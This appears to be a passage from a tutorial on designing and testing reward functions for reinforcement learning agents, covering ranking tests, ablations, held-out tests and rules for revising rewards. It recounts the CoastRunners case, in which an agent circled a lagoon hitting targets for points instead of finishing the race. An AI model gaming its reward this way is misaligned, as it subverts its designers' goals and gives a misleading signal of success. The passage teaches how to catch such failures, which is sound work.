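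Watching videos would not reliably catch that last case, because force is hard to see. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple arm tasks, but at only 0.36 for the assistance tasks. A designer should therefore log forces and speeds as well as video. The ranking test can also include a script that tries to cheat, which takes little work to write.

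### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case of reward hacking. An agent learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. According to a Manhattan Institute article that quotes the post, the agent found a lagoon with three targets and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored more than it could have by completing the course normally.

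Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and changed the optimal policy. The ranking test would have caught this before training if the designers had included a boat that circles the lagoon. For example, if the full course had 60 targets that each counted once, 20 laps of the lagoon would earn the same points. Circling is an obvious behaviour to include because the 1998 bicycle agent had failed in the same way.

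The logs would also have shown the fault at the first evaluation after the agent began circling, because the score was rising but the boat never finished. A score above the maximum for a normal race is the first pattern in the table. Counting each target only once would have removed the incentive to circle.

### Ablations and held-out tests

In an ablation, the designer removes one part of the reward and trains the agent again. The designer should train with the full reward, with each shaping term removed in turn, and with the sparse reward alone, then compare true success across the runs. The sparse-reward run is easy to forget, but it sometimes has the most true success.

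A small difference between a few runs is weak evidence that shaping helps. If 9 of 10 runs learn the task with shaping and 6 of 10 learn it without, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Booth and colleagues add that if the designer tuned the reward with a component in place, removing that component can hurt performance simply because the reward no longer fits the learner. Each version therefore needs a similar amount of tuning, and the final comparison should include a second algorithm or discount factor.

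The designer should also keep some starting states and layouts out of the design process. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that designers choose a reward with particular situations in mind, so it may encourage the wrong behaviour elsewhere. One example is the experts' rewards that worked only when food and water were in adjacent corners. The held-out situations should include some easy ones, because a reward can fail there too. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

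The designer needs to test references in the same way. With the 14-step reference, the closeness reward is higher for the direct finish than for the detour, 14.00 to 13.05. With the 18-step recording as the reference, it is higher for the detour, 17.39 to 13.12. For a learned progress measure, the designer can compare the rewards for unseen successes and failures, as in the test of RARM on folded cloth, but the successes and failures should come from the same policy.

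### When to stop or revise

A reversal in the ranking test justifies revising the reward before training, unless the true difference between the two trajectories is trivial. During training, a reasonable rule is to pause when the shaped return has risen over three evaluations in a row but the success rate has not. Each evaluation needs enough episodes to detect a change in success rate. With 100 episodes per evaluation, two success rates near 50% must differ by about 14 percentage points to be two standard errors apart.

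The designer then watches the failed episodes and compares their returns with those of corrected versions. If a failed episode has the higher return, the designer revises the reward, adds that failure to the ranking test and restarts training. If the corrected version already has the higher return, the designer should look at exploration, the choice of potential or the algorithm's settings rather than change the goal reward or add another penalty.

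Revision should stop when the shaped reward beats the sparse one on new training runs by more than chance would explain, or when changes no longer help. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found diminishing returns from extra rounds of automated revision, probably because later rounds mostly adjusted weights. The held-out starts, layouts and references are for the final test. If the agent fails that test and the designer revises the reward in response, the next final test needs new starts, layouts and references.
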